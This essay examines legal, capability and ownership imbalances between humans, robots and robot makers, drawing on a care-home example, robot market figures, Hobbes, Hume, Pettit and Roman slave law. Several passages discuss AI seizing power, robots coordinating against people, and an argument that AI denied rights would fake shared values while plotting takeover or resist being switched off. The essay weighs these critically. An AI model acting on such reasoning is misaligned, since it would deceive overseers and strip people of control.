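# The imbalance of power between humans and AI robots, and how law and economic institutions might manage it

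## Three imbalances: people over robots, robots over people, owners over everyone else

Law, economics and political philosophy all study the balance of power between humans and robots, meaning who can do what to whom once machines that run on artificial intelligence (AI) work in factories, shops and homes. The law currently lets people own robots outright, much as they own cars. Robots may come to outperform the people around them. Those who own or control robots, usually companies, may also gain power over everyone else. These imbalances are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

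A robot is a machine, such as a self-navigating vacuum cleaner, that senses its surroundings, uses software to decide what to do, and acts on the physical world. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), the trade body that counts the world's robots, uses narrower terms from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes (typically an arm on a factory floor) and a service robot as one that does useful tasks for humans or equipment. A humanoid is a robot of roughly human shape, on legs or sometimes on wheels.

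An AI system is the software that makes decisions, whether or not it has a body. A chatbot on a phone is an AI system but not a robot, because it can suggest a meal but can't physically serve one.

In economics, capital is what people own and use to produce goods or services, such as a baker's oven. The baker earns a wage for working, while the oven's owner, who may or may not be the baker, earns a return on it. A robot used in a business is also capital, even when it does the work the baker used to do.

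A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, separates natural persons, who qualify by being human, from juridical persons, on whom the law confers the status. A supermarket company, for example, owns its shelves and signs its lease, and a customer who slips on a wet floor sues the company, not its shareholders. Some legal systems also recognise non-corporate legal persons, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Robots have received only symbolic recognition, such as the "citizenship" Saudi Arabia gave a humanoid robot, Sophia, in 2017, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt. In his view, most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

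### One care home

Suppose a care home leases a dozen humanoid robots to bring meals, fold laundry and help residents out of their chairs. Some care homes are already close to this. *How large is China's companion robot market?*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a wheeled humanoid that delivers necessities, folds clothes and tidies tabletops at a nursing home in Shenzhen. In October 2026 the Japanese care-home operator Charm Care agreed to buy ¥300 million of shares in donut robotics, a Tokyo start-up that wants to bring its humanoid into such homes. The two firms' experiments began in July, according to the start-up's own press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Leasing robots is also common. Renting is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States, according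 to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

The legal imbalance is currently total, because people hold rights over robots and robots hold none over people. The manager of the home may switch a robot off at any time, for any reason or none, and the robot cannot claim wages or go to court. If she smashes it in a temper, she will owe money to the leasing company, as she would for a dented hire car. Whether this imbalance wrongs anybody depends on whether a robot can feel or want anything. Chesterman, drawing on the legal scholar Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart, warns of the "android fallacy", the temptation to credit a system with moral agency because it behaves sociably. People could easily make that mistake about a robot that chats with them over the laundry.

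The robots in the example are also stronger and faster than the residents. A woman of eighty-eight with a bad hip cannot push one away, and property law will not help her in that moment. A capability imbalance exists wherever one side can do more than the other, physically or mentally, regardless of the law. A robot that remembers every conversation, for example, has an advantage over a forgetful resident. In Shenzhen, a small walking robot already listens to residents' stories and offers words of comfort.

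Factories have spent money for decades to manage the physical version of this imbalance. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that only about $20 of every $100 that firms spend on deploying robots buys the machine, while the rest pays for safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. Jacobs reports this estimate in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* and adds that humanoids might avoid some of the expense because they weigh less. Tesla's Optimus weighs 125 pounds (57 kilograms), and the G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree weighs 77 pounds (35 kilograms). But a 57-kilogram robot could still injure a frail person by falling on them, and a care home cannot fence off a machine whose job is to help people stand up. Engineers can limit its grip or make it keep its distance, but John Black of Brain Corp told The Standard (*Robots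 pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, 2026) that the newest control models do not always behave the same way twice, and he thinks they are nowhere near safe enough. Black has a commercial interest in this view because his company's robots stick to narrow jobs like floor cleaning, but his point about predictability does not depend on that interest.

The maker controls the robots' software and can change overnight what they will and will not do. If the home has let its night staff go, the maker can also raise the price at renewal and expect the home to pay. The residents have no contract with the maker and may not know its name. This is the ownership imbalance, in which people who own or control robots hold power through them over people who do not. It also affects the care assistants, whose jobs and wages are at stake. Charm Care's shares in its supplier may give it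 a little more say than an ordinary customer has.

### Why the imbalances can move in opposite directions

These three imbalances can change independently. Suppose a robot that drops cups is replaced ten years later by one that can carry a resident downstairs. The manager has the same legal right to switch off either machine, but if the new one could also overpower the night staff, she might no longer be able to use that right. The robot would then have the advantage in capability, even though the law still favoured people as completely as before.

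Suppose instead that legislators make robots legal persons to correct the imbalance in the law. The legal imbalance would shrink, but Chesterman shows how the ownership imbalance could grow. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, even if the car owned nothing. In the care home, a resident with a broken hip would be suing a machine with no money, while its maker was protected from liability. A law could require the robot to hold money or insurance, so this result is not inevitable, but legal personhood alone would produce it.

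Safety measures can also reduce one imbalance while worsening another. A remote switch that lets the maker halt every robot at once protects residents from machines stronger than they are, but it also lets the maker shut down the home in a dispute over fees. Ownership can also change independently. If the residents' families jointly owned the robots and could alter the software, better robots would have a greater advantage over the residents without giving an outside firm more power over them.

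The imbalance between owners and everyone else can be large even while robots are still not very capable. Some humanoids work only because a person elsewhere steers them, which engineers call teleoperation. Such a robot has no better judgement than a human, because a human is making its decisions. But whoever employs the operator can use the robot to see and handle things in a resident's bedroom.

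The independence may be temporary, since in the long run the more capable side may get to write the law. Chesterman takes this possibility seriously for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking in every domain, where the question might become whether the machines recognise us as persons. But this possibility does not help legislators decide what to do in the meantime, while people still write the rules and the machines cannot reliably do simple physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

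### Robots in late 2026

Factories worldwide had about five million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026), a Romanian report on the same statistics, puts the total at 5.08 million, with 603,000 installed that year. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with 36,219. IFR expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Many industrial robots are arms that repeat one motion all day, such as welding the same seam on every car door, which requires no modern AI.

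Service robots are more numerous, and most do more mundane work. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 for professional use in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million to consumers, mainly for housework. These totals cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Humanoids are a small part of all this, and estimates of their number vary. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025. Its rival IDC counted about 18,000, with revenue of some $440 million, according to CGTN (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations. IFR's figure is only about 7,000, because it covers machines above 140 centimetres for commercial and professional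 work and leaves out research and entertainment. The height rule alone excludes Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling models, which is about four feet (122 centimetres) tall.

All the counts show humanoid robot shipments rising steeply. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, while Smart Analytics Global estimates 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, about as many as Counterpoint counted in all of 2025, which took the year's total past 38,000.

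A few Chinese companies make most humanoid robots. AgiBot shipped around 9,700 in the first half of the year and Unitree more than 7,000, together about three quarters of Counterpoint's total. By the third quarter, AgiBot's share had fallen to 28.8% and Unitree's to 26.1%, while UBTech's had risen to 19.8%. The five largest makers still held 85%. Smart Analytics Global puts the Chinese share of first-half shipments above 97%, with Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics far behind. A care home looking for a second supplier therefore has few choices. But the market is young and its ranking changes by the quarter, and a large share of such a small market does not yet give a company much power over anyone.

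Most humanoids do work that wouldn't make people depend on them. Counterpoint reports that in the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and producing training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% as industrial or commercial, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures unless "commercial" includes hired performers. Theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the growth in the third quarter, while humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Antena 3 reports that carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten.

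Humanoids can dependably do only a narrow range of tasks. Agility Robotics has deployed hundreds of its Digit robots to pick up and carry items in warehouses for customers that include Amazon. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, thinks moving boxes in controlled settings is feasible but a robot butler is out of reach. IFR finds that most present uses are specialised and often need a human teleoperator. Chris Matthieu, whose company RealSense makes cameras for robots, told The Standard that most of the humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or follow a fixed set of paths and chores. A person off to the side steered Neo, which the company 1X launched in October 2025 as a consumer-ready home robot. The Shenzhen nursing home's clothes-folding robot may well be better than Neo, but Global Times gives no failure rate. The helpful and lifelike home robot was "still mostly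 a pipe dream" as of June 2026, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

Robots' physical skill lags far behind AI software. Language models write fluent essays, and programs make trades and negotiate digital contracts on people's behalf, as Chesterman notes. The best yardstick for manual skill is a list of 15 tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old: open a door, make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a sock inside out. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, which Holson called wild. But its robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. The sock task alone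 required 176 successful demonstrations by a human operator. In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, such as making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find nobody who had announced a solution to any of them.

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. A year earlier the fastest robot had needed more than 20. A robot that fast could still be unable to make the beds in a care home. Running and dancing involve little besides the robot's own body, since, as the robotics executive Brian Machado put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow or a glass of water changes as soon as a hand closes on it, and differently each time. The main obstacle is software, which handles objects less well than words. Tesla's Optimus robots had arms good enough to serve drinks at a party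 in 2024, but apparently needed human operators because the software could not manage the job. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot blames a lack of data, and companies now film people cooking at home and workers in an Indian textile workshop to get more.

Forecasts differ on how long the lag will last. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, expects robot companies to supply skills that last five or ten minutes and general-purpose AI companies to supply the long-range planning. If he is right, robots could improve quickly once they have the basic skills, because AI planning is already further ahead. Understanding AI doubts that planning and physical skills can be separated so cleanly, since people revise their plans based on what they learn while working with their hands. It estimates that the remaining obstacles, including cost and safety, will take many years and perhaps decades to overcome.

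## What power is, and when an imbalance of it matters

A robot maker's power over a care home depends on what the home could do without the robot, so better robots would not automatically give anyone more power. Even if a humanoid learned to make beds as well as a care assistant does, the home could still send it back, provided the home had kept its staff or could lease a similar machine elsewhere.

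### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as a personal attribute, like height. Researchers would ask who held power in a town and then rank the names, although a man who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. "X has power" means nothing, he argued, until the speaker adds over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

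power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants something that A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by switching. An employee who can easily get another job depends less on her current employer. Emerson left how the two factors combine to be determined by experiment, so his equation gives the direction in which power shifts but not the amount.

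A care home with no night staff of its own depends heavily on the maker of its robots, but the maker may also depend on the home. A start-up whose only customer is that home needs it far more than a firm with a thousand customers would. If each side depends heavily on the other, their power is balanced, but each can still make the other do a great deal.

Emerson derived four ways to reduce an imbalance. The weaker side can want the thing less, so the manager could decide that she doesn't need robots at night. It can find another source, so she could keep two night assistants on the payroll. It can make itself more valuable to the stronger side. She could offer the maker recordings of real care work, which robot companies want for training, though the residents might object. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining with others in the same position, so she could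 bargain jointly with every other home in the region. Emerson distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side learns to mind the stronger side's demands less. Residents who get used to a camera in the bedroom may suffer less from it, but the maker has as much power over them as before.

He thought this idea of dependence covered most forms of power, but physical force fits it awkwardly. A resident gripped by a malfunctioning robot only wants it to let go, and she would be in the same trouble if she had never relied on a robot. Capability therefore needs separate attention, even if most of the maker's power comes from being needed.

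### What an alternative is worth

Bargaining power is the ability to get a good share from a deal, and a formula that bears the name of the mathematician John Nash puts numbers on it. Suppose a worker and an owner can produce something together if they agree on how to divide it. Each has an outside option, meaning what that side would get with no deal. The surplus is whatever they produce together beyond the sum of their outside options. In the simplest version, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

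worker's share = worker's option + ½ × (output − worker's option − owner's option)

The owner's share follows the same pattern. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. When the gains must add up to a fixed sum, that product is largest when they are equal.

For example, a worker and an owner might produce 100 together, when the worker could earn 40 elsewhere and the owner could make 20 without her. Working together gives them a surplus of 40. If they split this surplus equally, the worker gets 60 and the owner gets 40. Once a robot can do most of her job, the owner could make 80 without her, and she could earn only 10 elsewhere because other employers can buy the same robot.

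| | Worker's option | Owner's option | Surplus | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| If only the worker's option fell | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Once the robot can replace her | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |

She has lost three quarters of her pay without becoming worse at her job, since the two of them still produce 100 together. A third of the loss comes from her poorer prospects elsewhere and two thirds from the owner's new ability to manage without her. If the robot had improved the owner's option to 80 while she could still earn 40 elsewhere, they would have had nothing to bargain over, because they would make 120 apart. She would have left and earned 40, which is less than she earned before but much more than 15. The robot's availability to every employer at once hurts her most.

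The equal split is an idealisation. It assumes that both sides know the figures, care about money in the same way and can wait equally long for an agreement. A worker with rent due on Friday usually can't wait as long as the employer. A minimum wage law can also change the split. A union helps its members in Emerson's fourth way, by denying the employer other workers, but it can't withhold the robots' labour. By the same reasoning, the maker can charge more at renewal once the home has let its night staff go, because the home's outside option is worse.

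### Formal and actual power

The law gives the manager formal power over the robots, including the right to switch them off. Actual power comes from strength, numbers, skill or being needed, regardless of legal rights. If switching off the robots would leave forty residents stuck in bed, the manager can't use that right in practice. The maker has no legal right to decide when residents go to bed, but it could do so in practice by issuing a software update that sent every robot to its charger at nine.

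The philosopher David Hume noticed such a gap in 1751. He wrote that in many nations the law barred women from owning property, and men together had the strength to keep it that way. Yet he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society through charm and skill in persuasion. Many wives of the time might still have preferred a legal right to own property over having to rely on persuasion.

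Formal power can also outweigh actual power when other people will help enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) includes the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's example of a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slave owner on the road. For a few minutes the robber can do what he likes, but the courts, the patrols and the neighbours will take the owner's side, and any of them may seize the robber tomorrow. A robot that overpowered a resident in an empty corridor would have a similarly brief advantage, because by morning the manager could call on the police and an engineer to help enforce her legal right.

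### Hobbes on why equals make peace

Thomas Hobbes based a theory of peace on the fact that no human being is strong enough to be safe from the rest. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he admitted that some people are plainly stronger than others, but argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, and offered as evidence, partly in jest, that nearly everyone seems content with his own share of wisdom.

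This equality first leads to conflict. People with similar abilities have similar hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each fears attack, and the safest course is to strike first. Without a common power that they all fear, they live in a state of war, where nobody farms or builds because somebody else may take the result. But since nobody can win such a war for good, everyone has a reason to end it. Fear of death inclines people towards peace, as does the hope of earning a comfortable life by their own work, and by reasoning they can find terms on which to agree.

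The argument depends on nobody being strong enough to defeat everyone else. Hobbes acknowledged in chapter 31 that if there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", there would have been no reason for that man not to rule everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, which he derived from God's omnipotence and not from the creation of the world. A machine that no group of people could defeat would also have irresistible power.

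No robot today is close to being too powerful for people to defeat. A humanoid stops working when its battery runs down, and people are much better at secret plots. Still, secret plots and alliances, which Hobbes thought made people roughly equal, might not always protect people from robots. Destroying one robot achieves little if the same software runs in ten thousand others, and those robots could join forces over a network faster than people could organise against them. People would keep some control over robots as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories, but that control would weaken if robots took over those jobs too.

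### Hume's case, with robots and then people as the weak side

Hume considered the case where one side has no power over the other. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argued that justice, by which he mainly meant the rules of property, exists only because it is useful. If food and clothing were unlimited, nobody would need to own them, and after a shipwreck people seize whatever might save them, whoever owns it. He then imagined creatures living among us who could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. The strong could break the rules of justice against them without consequence, so the rules would be useless between the two groups. Humanity would require us to treat the creatures gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could own nothing against our will, since "our permission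 is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

Suppose the care home's robots could reason and want things but had no means of resisting. On Hume's argument, the manager should treat them gently but could take anything they had. Present law is close to this, except that it does not require her to be gentle. The robots would no longer fit Hume's description once the home could not run without them, because they could make their resentment felt by refusing to lift anyone until the home met their terms.

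By Hume's argument, machines that far exceeded people in both strength and intelligence would owe people gentle treatment at most, and a family would keep its house only as long as the machines allowed. Even gentle treatment is doubtful, because Hume relied on compassion to restrain the strong, and a machine might have none. So anyone who uses his argument to justify owning robots that think and want things must also accept that if such robots became too powerful to resist, it would be no injustice for them to own people.

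Many philosophers think justice depends on moral status rather than strength. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake because of some feature it has, such as the ability to suffer. One of Hume's own examples supports this view. He wrote that Europeans imagined themselves so superior to American "Indians" that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. A follower of Hume can say that the Europeans misjudged the gap in strength. But this implies that taking Native Americans' land would not have been unjust if the gap had been as large as the Europeans supposed, which is hard to believe.

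A harder case for Hume is a care home resident with advanced dementia and no relatives. She can't resist and will never complain, yet a care assistant who pockets her ring does her an injustice, not merely an unkindness. Hume's defenders can reply, fairly convincingly, that everyone who expects to grow old benefits from a rule that protects the helpless. But humans and robots would not expect to become each other. If the strong side will never be in the weak side's position, this reply fails, and only moral status is left to support a claim of justice.

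Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that anyone who builds a being with moral status has strong reasons to treat it well, and that sophisticated AI systems may eventually have just claims to autonomy and political rights. He thinks humans have no deep right to power over such systems. But he wants people to keep control until they better understand the choice to give it up, partly because some systems may try to seize power and partly because almost nobody currently knows how to tell which ones deserve moral concern.

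*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the more demanding argument that AI systems which count as natural agents need legal rights, including the right to modify themselves and protection from any interference they do not consent to. Without these rights, it argues, they will have an incentive to pretend to share human values while plotting a takeover. The argument is close to Hobbes's, since it offers the other side terms in order to avoid a war. But it assumes that the machines already want things that people would deny them. If they do, a right against all interference would mean people lost the ability to switch them off before knowing whether they were peaceful. Carlsmith's order of events is safer for people, but if some of the machines already have moral status, people may be wronging them while the inquiry continues.

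### The kindly master

People could also object to being under another's power even if they were certain to be treated well. Roman writers held that a slave was unfree however kind the master, and *Domination and Subordination*, by the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), builds on that idea. In Pettit's account, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do so. It dominates the other if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. They speak with the employer's permission, which the employer could withdraw.

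The residents may be in the same position. Suppose the maker could look through the robots' cameras or change the evening routine, but has never misused either power and employs only considerate people. The residents are well treated, and that matters greatly to them. But their privacy depends on the maker's continuing goodwill, which a new owner or a bad financial year could end. For Pettit, they lack freedom even if neither ever happens. The maker must be aware of its power to dominate them, but a resident can be dominated without ever having heard of the maker.

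*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to the companies that develop AI, arguing that the technology gives them power over individuals and communities whether or not they interfere. Jonne Maas argues in a dissertation that people subject to AI systems in fields such as healthcare can be under the developers' uncontrolled power. Warehouse and delivery workers already face something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes algorithms that assign their workloads, cut their paid hours and even dismiss them, usually without giving them a way to contest the decision. Most followers of Pettit would attribute this domination to the people or firms behind the software, because they think only agents can dominate.

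Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to superintelligence, with people as the weaker side. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". A pet with a kind owner can roam the house, but only while the owner allows it. To the reply that a friendly machine would interfere only in our interests, Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator unless people can effectively resist. He thinks we would be unfree even if the machine would never want to harm us, because it could still do so if it wanted to. Only a design that made it impossible for the machine to want to harm us would help, and he doubts that anyone could impose one on a superintelligence. He concludes that people should halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

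The most serious objection is that this account covers too many relationships. A nurse who helps a frail man downstairs could push him, and the philosopher Marilyn Friedman argues that on Pettit's account loving care is as suspect as tyranny. One reply is to count only interference that a person could get away with. A nurse who pushed a patient would face prison and disgrace, and Pettit accepts that social norms as well as law can provide enough security. People pass his "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A patient can pass that test with a nurse who answers to the courts.

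This reply fails for a robot, because nobody can send it to prison or shame it in front of its colleagues. The restraint must come from its design or from penalties on whoever controls it. The residents' freedom therefore depends much more on whether somebody can inspect the software and punish the maker than on how gently the robot speaks. Being able to leave would also protect them, but moving to another home is hard at eighty-eight. Frank Lovett, another theorist in this tradition, argued in his earlier work that people who can easily leave a relationship depend on it too little to be dominated.

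The philosopher Niko Kolodny prefers a complaint about subordination, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks subordination can hold only between individual people, since ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. Subordination therefore doesn't describe the ownership imbalance well, because the stronger side is usually a company. Domination fits better, because a collective body can have the power to interfere.

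### Whether dominating a robot wrongs it

The manager has more complete power over the robots than the maker has over the residents. Whether she dominates them depends first on whether they are agents, which in this tradition means that they act intentionally on beliefs and desires. A robot that tries another corridor when one is blocked has goals of a sort, and she can remove its options. But if nothing can go well or badly for the robot, her power cannot harm it.

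Pettit and Kolodny agree that domination matters only insofar as its victims are natural persons. That would exclude robots, but they assume it in a debate about what states owe their citizens and do not argue for it as a claim about machines. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* extends the objection to domination to animals, which can suffer interference without being political agents. If that extension is sound, dominating a robot that could suffer would be wrong even if the robot could not vote or argue in court, and even if its manager treated it kindly.

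Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building robots that want to serve, so that nobody has to overrule them. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales compares such machines with the Deltas of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a caste bred and conditioned to be ideal servants. He suggests that the Deltas are wronged partly because other people made them as tools for satisfying those people's desires, which seems to impair the Deltas' autonomy. He presumes that shaping AI systems this way raises no moral concern while they lack moral status, but it might if they come to matter morally. A robot's cheerful obedience would then be weak evidence that its treatment was acceptable, because its makers would have produced the cheerfulness too. We can judge the residents' case without settling whether robots matter morally, because the residents clearly have interests.

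## Roman slaves who ran businesses, and the proposal to treat robots the same way

A Roman master had almost complete formal power over his slaves, yet some slaves ran his shops, captained his ships and managed his bank while he was away. Robots are also property, and they may come to buy, sell and cause damage without instructions. Several lawyers have therefore looked to Roman law for ways to handle robots, although the Romans were mostly trying to solve a problem about trade.

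### Why merchants needed somebody to sue

A Roman master owned anything his slave acquired but was not liable for the slave's debts, and creditors could not take the slave to court. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel 2021) quotes the Roman maxim that slaves can make their master's condition better but not worse. A merchant who sold a slave ten jars of oil on credit could therefore lose the oil and never be paid. Late in the republic, jurists came to accept that the slave had a "natural" obligation to pay, which meant that he could not reclaim money he had paid, but no court would make him pay. Merchants had good reason to avoid dealing with slaves, which was bad for masters who wanted their slaves to trade.

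The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, dealt with this by letting creditors sue the master. The second-century jurist Gaius described each of these lawsuits, called actions, in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. The Digest, a collection of earlier jurists' opinions that the emperor Justinian published in the sixth century, discusses them at greater length. Scott (1932) translated it into English in *The Digest or Pandects*. How much a master had to pay depended mostly on how far he had involved himself. If he had told the slave to make the deal, he owed the whole price, because the other party had relied on the master's credit.

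### The fund

Some slaves traded with a peculium, a fund that the master owned but let them manage. The jurist Ulpian thought the fund got its name because it was small, but it could include land, debts owed to the slave, and even other slaves with funds of their own. The master could reduce the fund or take it back at any time. Deibel adds that one slave could have several funds, each protected from the debts of the others.

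A creditor could sue the master by the action de peculio ("concerning the fund"), even if the master had never heard of the deal. The master was liable only up to the value of the fund, and he could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. The jurists justified this deduction by presuming that the master was more diligent than other creditors and had already collected what he was owed. In Scott's translation, the rest of the fund went to whichever creditor first won a judgment, so a slower creditor might get nothing.

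The limit did not apply to money that had benefited the master. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay one of his master's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The master must repay the first 5,000 in full, and the rest only up to the value of the fund.

A master who knew that his slave was trading with the fund lost the right to take what the slave owed him before other creditors were paid. According to Ulpian, this applied even if the master had only known and failed to object. Under the action called tributoria, he had to share the trading stock and its proceeds with the other creditors in proportion to what the slave owed each of them. He divided them himself, and any creditor he cheated could sue. In a case the jurist Julian discussed, the stock was worth 30 gold coins, the master had lent 15 and two outsiders had lent 30 between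 them. The master should have taken 10 and given the outsiders 10 each. If he took 15, he still owed them five between them.

### Managers and ship's captains

Masters faced greater liability when they appointed someone to run a business. Under the actio institoria, named after the institor, or manager, a creditor could recover the full amount of any debt the manager incurred for the business. The jurist Labeo applied this to a baker who regularly sent a slave out to sell bread and let customers pay in advance. If the slave stopped delivering, the baker was liable.

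The debt had to come from the manager's job. A manager whose job was to buy goods could not bind his master by selling them. A master could also forbid contracts with a particular slave, but he had to post a notice where customers would see it. According to Ulpian, in Scott's translation, the notice had to be in plain letters that people could read from the ground, in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain washed it away, the master was liable again. If the master kept changing his mind about whom the manager could deal with, everyone who had made a contract could sue him, because they should not be deceived.

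The actio exercitoria likewise made a shipowner liable for his captain's contracts. Ulpian thought this was needed more for captains than for shop managers, because a merchant could usually make inquiries about a manager but often had no time or opportunity to investigate a captain. The shipowner was liable even for the acts of a deputy he had forbidden the captain to appoint. Lenders still had to take some care. The jurist Africanus doubted that a lender should recover money advanced to buy a sail on an island where none were for sale.

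A numerical example shows the differences. Suppose a slave called Stichus (a name the jurists often used in examples) has a fund of 1,000, all invested in a cloth shop. He owes 1,500 to outside suppliers and 300 to his master.

| What the master did | Action | Suppliers can recover | Effect on the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing of the shop | de peculio | 700 | Keeps 300 of the fund |
| Knew and did not object | tributoria | 833 | Keeps 167 of the fund |
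| Appointed Stichus to run it | institoria | 1,500 | Loses the fund and pays 500 more |

In the middle row, total debts of 1,800 compete for 1,000, so everyone gets the same fraction of what Stichus owes them:

suppliers' share = 1,000 × 1,500 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 833

The master loses 133 just because he knew about the shop and said nothing. But the tributoria reaches only the part of the fund that is in the business, so the suppliers gain from it only if that part is most of the fund. If Stichus had put 600 into cloth and 400 into a field, sharing the stock would give them only 500. They had to choose one action or the other, and suing on the whole fund would give them 700. Gaius thought creditors would usually be wise to sue on the whole fund for this reason.

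### Paying for harm or handing over the slave

If a slave stole something or damaged property, the victim could bring a noxal action against the master, who had to choose between paying the damages and surrendering the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's wrongdoing to cost his master more than the slave was worth. So if a slave worth 2,000 burned down a barn worth 5,000, the barn's owner might receive the slave and bear the remaining loss of 3,000.

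This liability followed the slave, so anyone who bought him became liable for harm he had done under his previous owner, and if he became free, the victim could sue him directly. But a master could not sue for wrongs his own slave did to him, because the law recognised no obligation between a master and a person in his power.

### Why masters gave slaves money and freedom

These actions gave merchants a reason to trust a slave but gave the slave no reason to work well. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea distinguished tasks that need effort from tasks that need care. An overseer can see when a digger stops and beat him until he starts again. Beatings are much less useful for getting accurate accounts from a bookkeeper, who can do expensive damage if he is frightened or resentful.

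The legal economist Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci emphasised information that only the slave had. When a shop in another town brings in little money, its owner can't easily tell whether the season was bad or the slave managing it stole the takings. If he punishes the slave for every bad month, he will often punish an honest man. A slave who expects to keep part of what he earns has a reason to make the shop do well, even when nobody is watching.

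A fund gave slaves something to work for, and some could hope to buy their freedom with it. The Digest mentions slaves who bound themselves to pay their masters in return for freedom. According to an estimate Deibel reports, Roman masters freed about a tenth of their slaves every five years in the early empire, and household slaves, who lived and worked close to their masters, were more likely to be freed than others. Freed slaves became citizens, but they faced some political restrictions and owed work to their former masters. The jurist Papinian discussed a banker who freed the slave running his counter and then kept him in the same job.

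In Emerson's terms, the master depended on such a slave and therefore had less power over him in practice than in law. But the slave's gains were insecure, because the master could take back the fund, including money the slave had saved to buy his freedom, and the slave could not sue him. Self-interest was the master's main restraint, since his other slaves were unlikely to work for a reward that he had just taken from one of them.

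Most slaves did not have even this much bargaining power. By the end of the first century BC, slaves made up about 35% of Italy's population, and close to half of them probably worked in the countryside. Deibel writes that masters treated most slaves inhumanely, with beatings, torture and sexual exploitation. The successful shop manager is prominent in the legal texts because merchants had money at stake in him.

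### What a robot could use

Andrew Katz in 2008 and Ugo Pagallo in 2013 compared robots and other artificial agents to slaves who traded with a peculium. Katz was thinking of online commerce, where a buyer may not know whether the seller is a person or a program. In Deibel's account, he proposed that a trust hold the program's fund and that a rating system give other traders some idea of whom they were dealing with. Pagallo, whom Chesterman quotes, called the peculium a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Deibel finds the Roman reasoning useful but does not recommend bringing back the Roman remedies.

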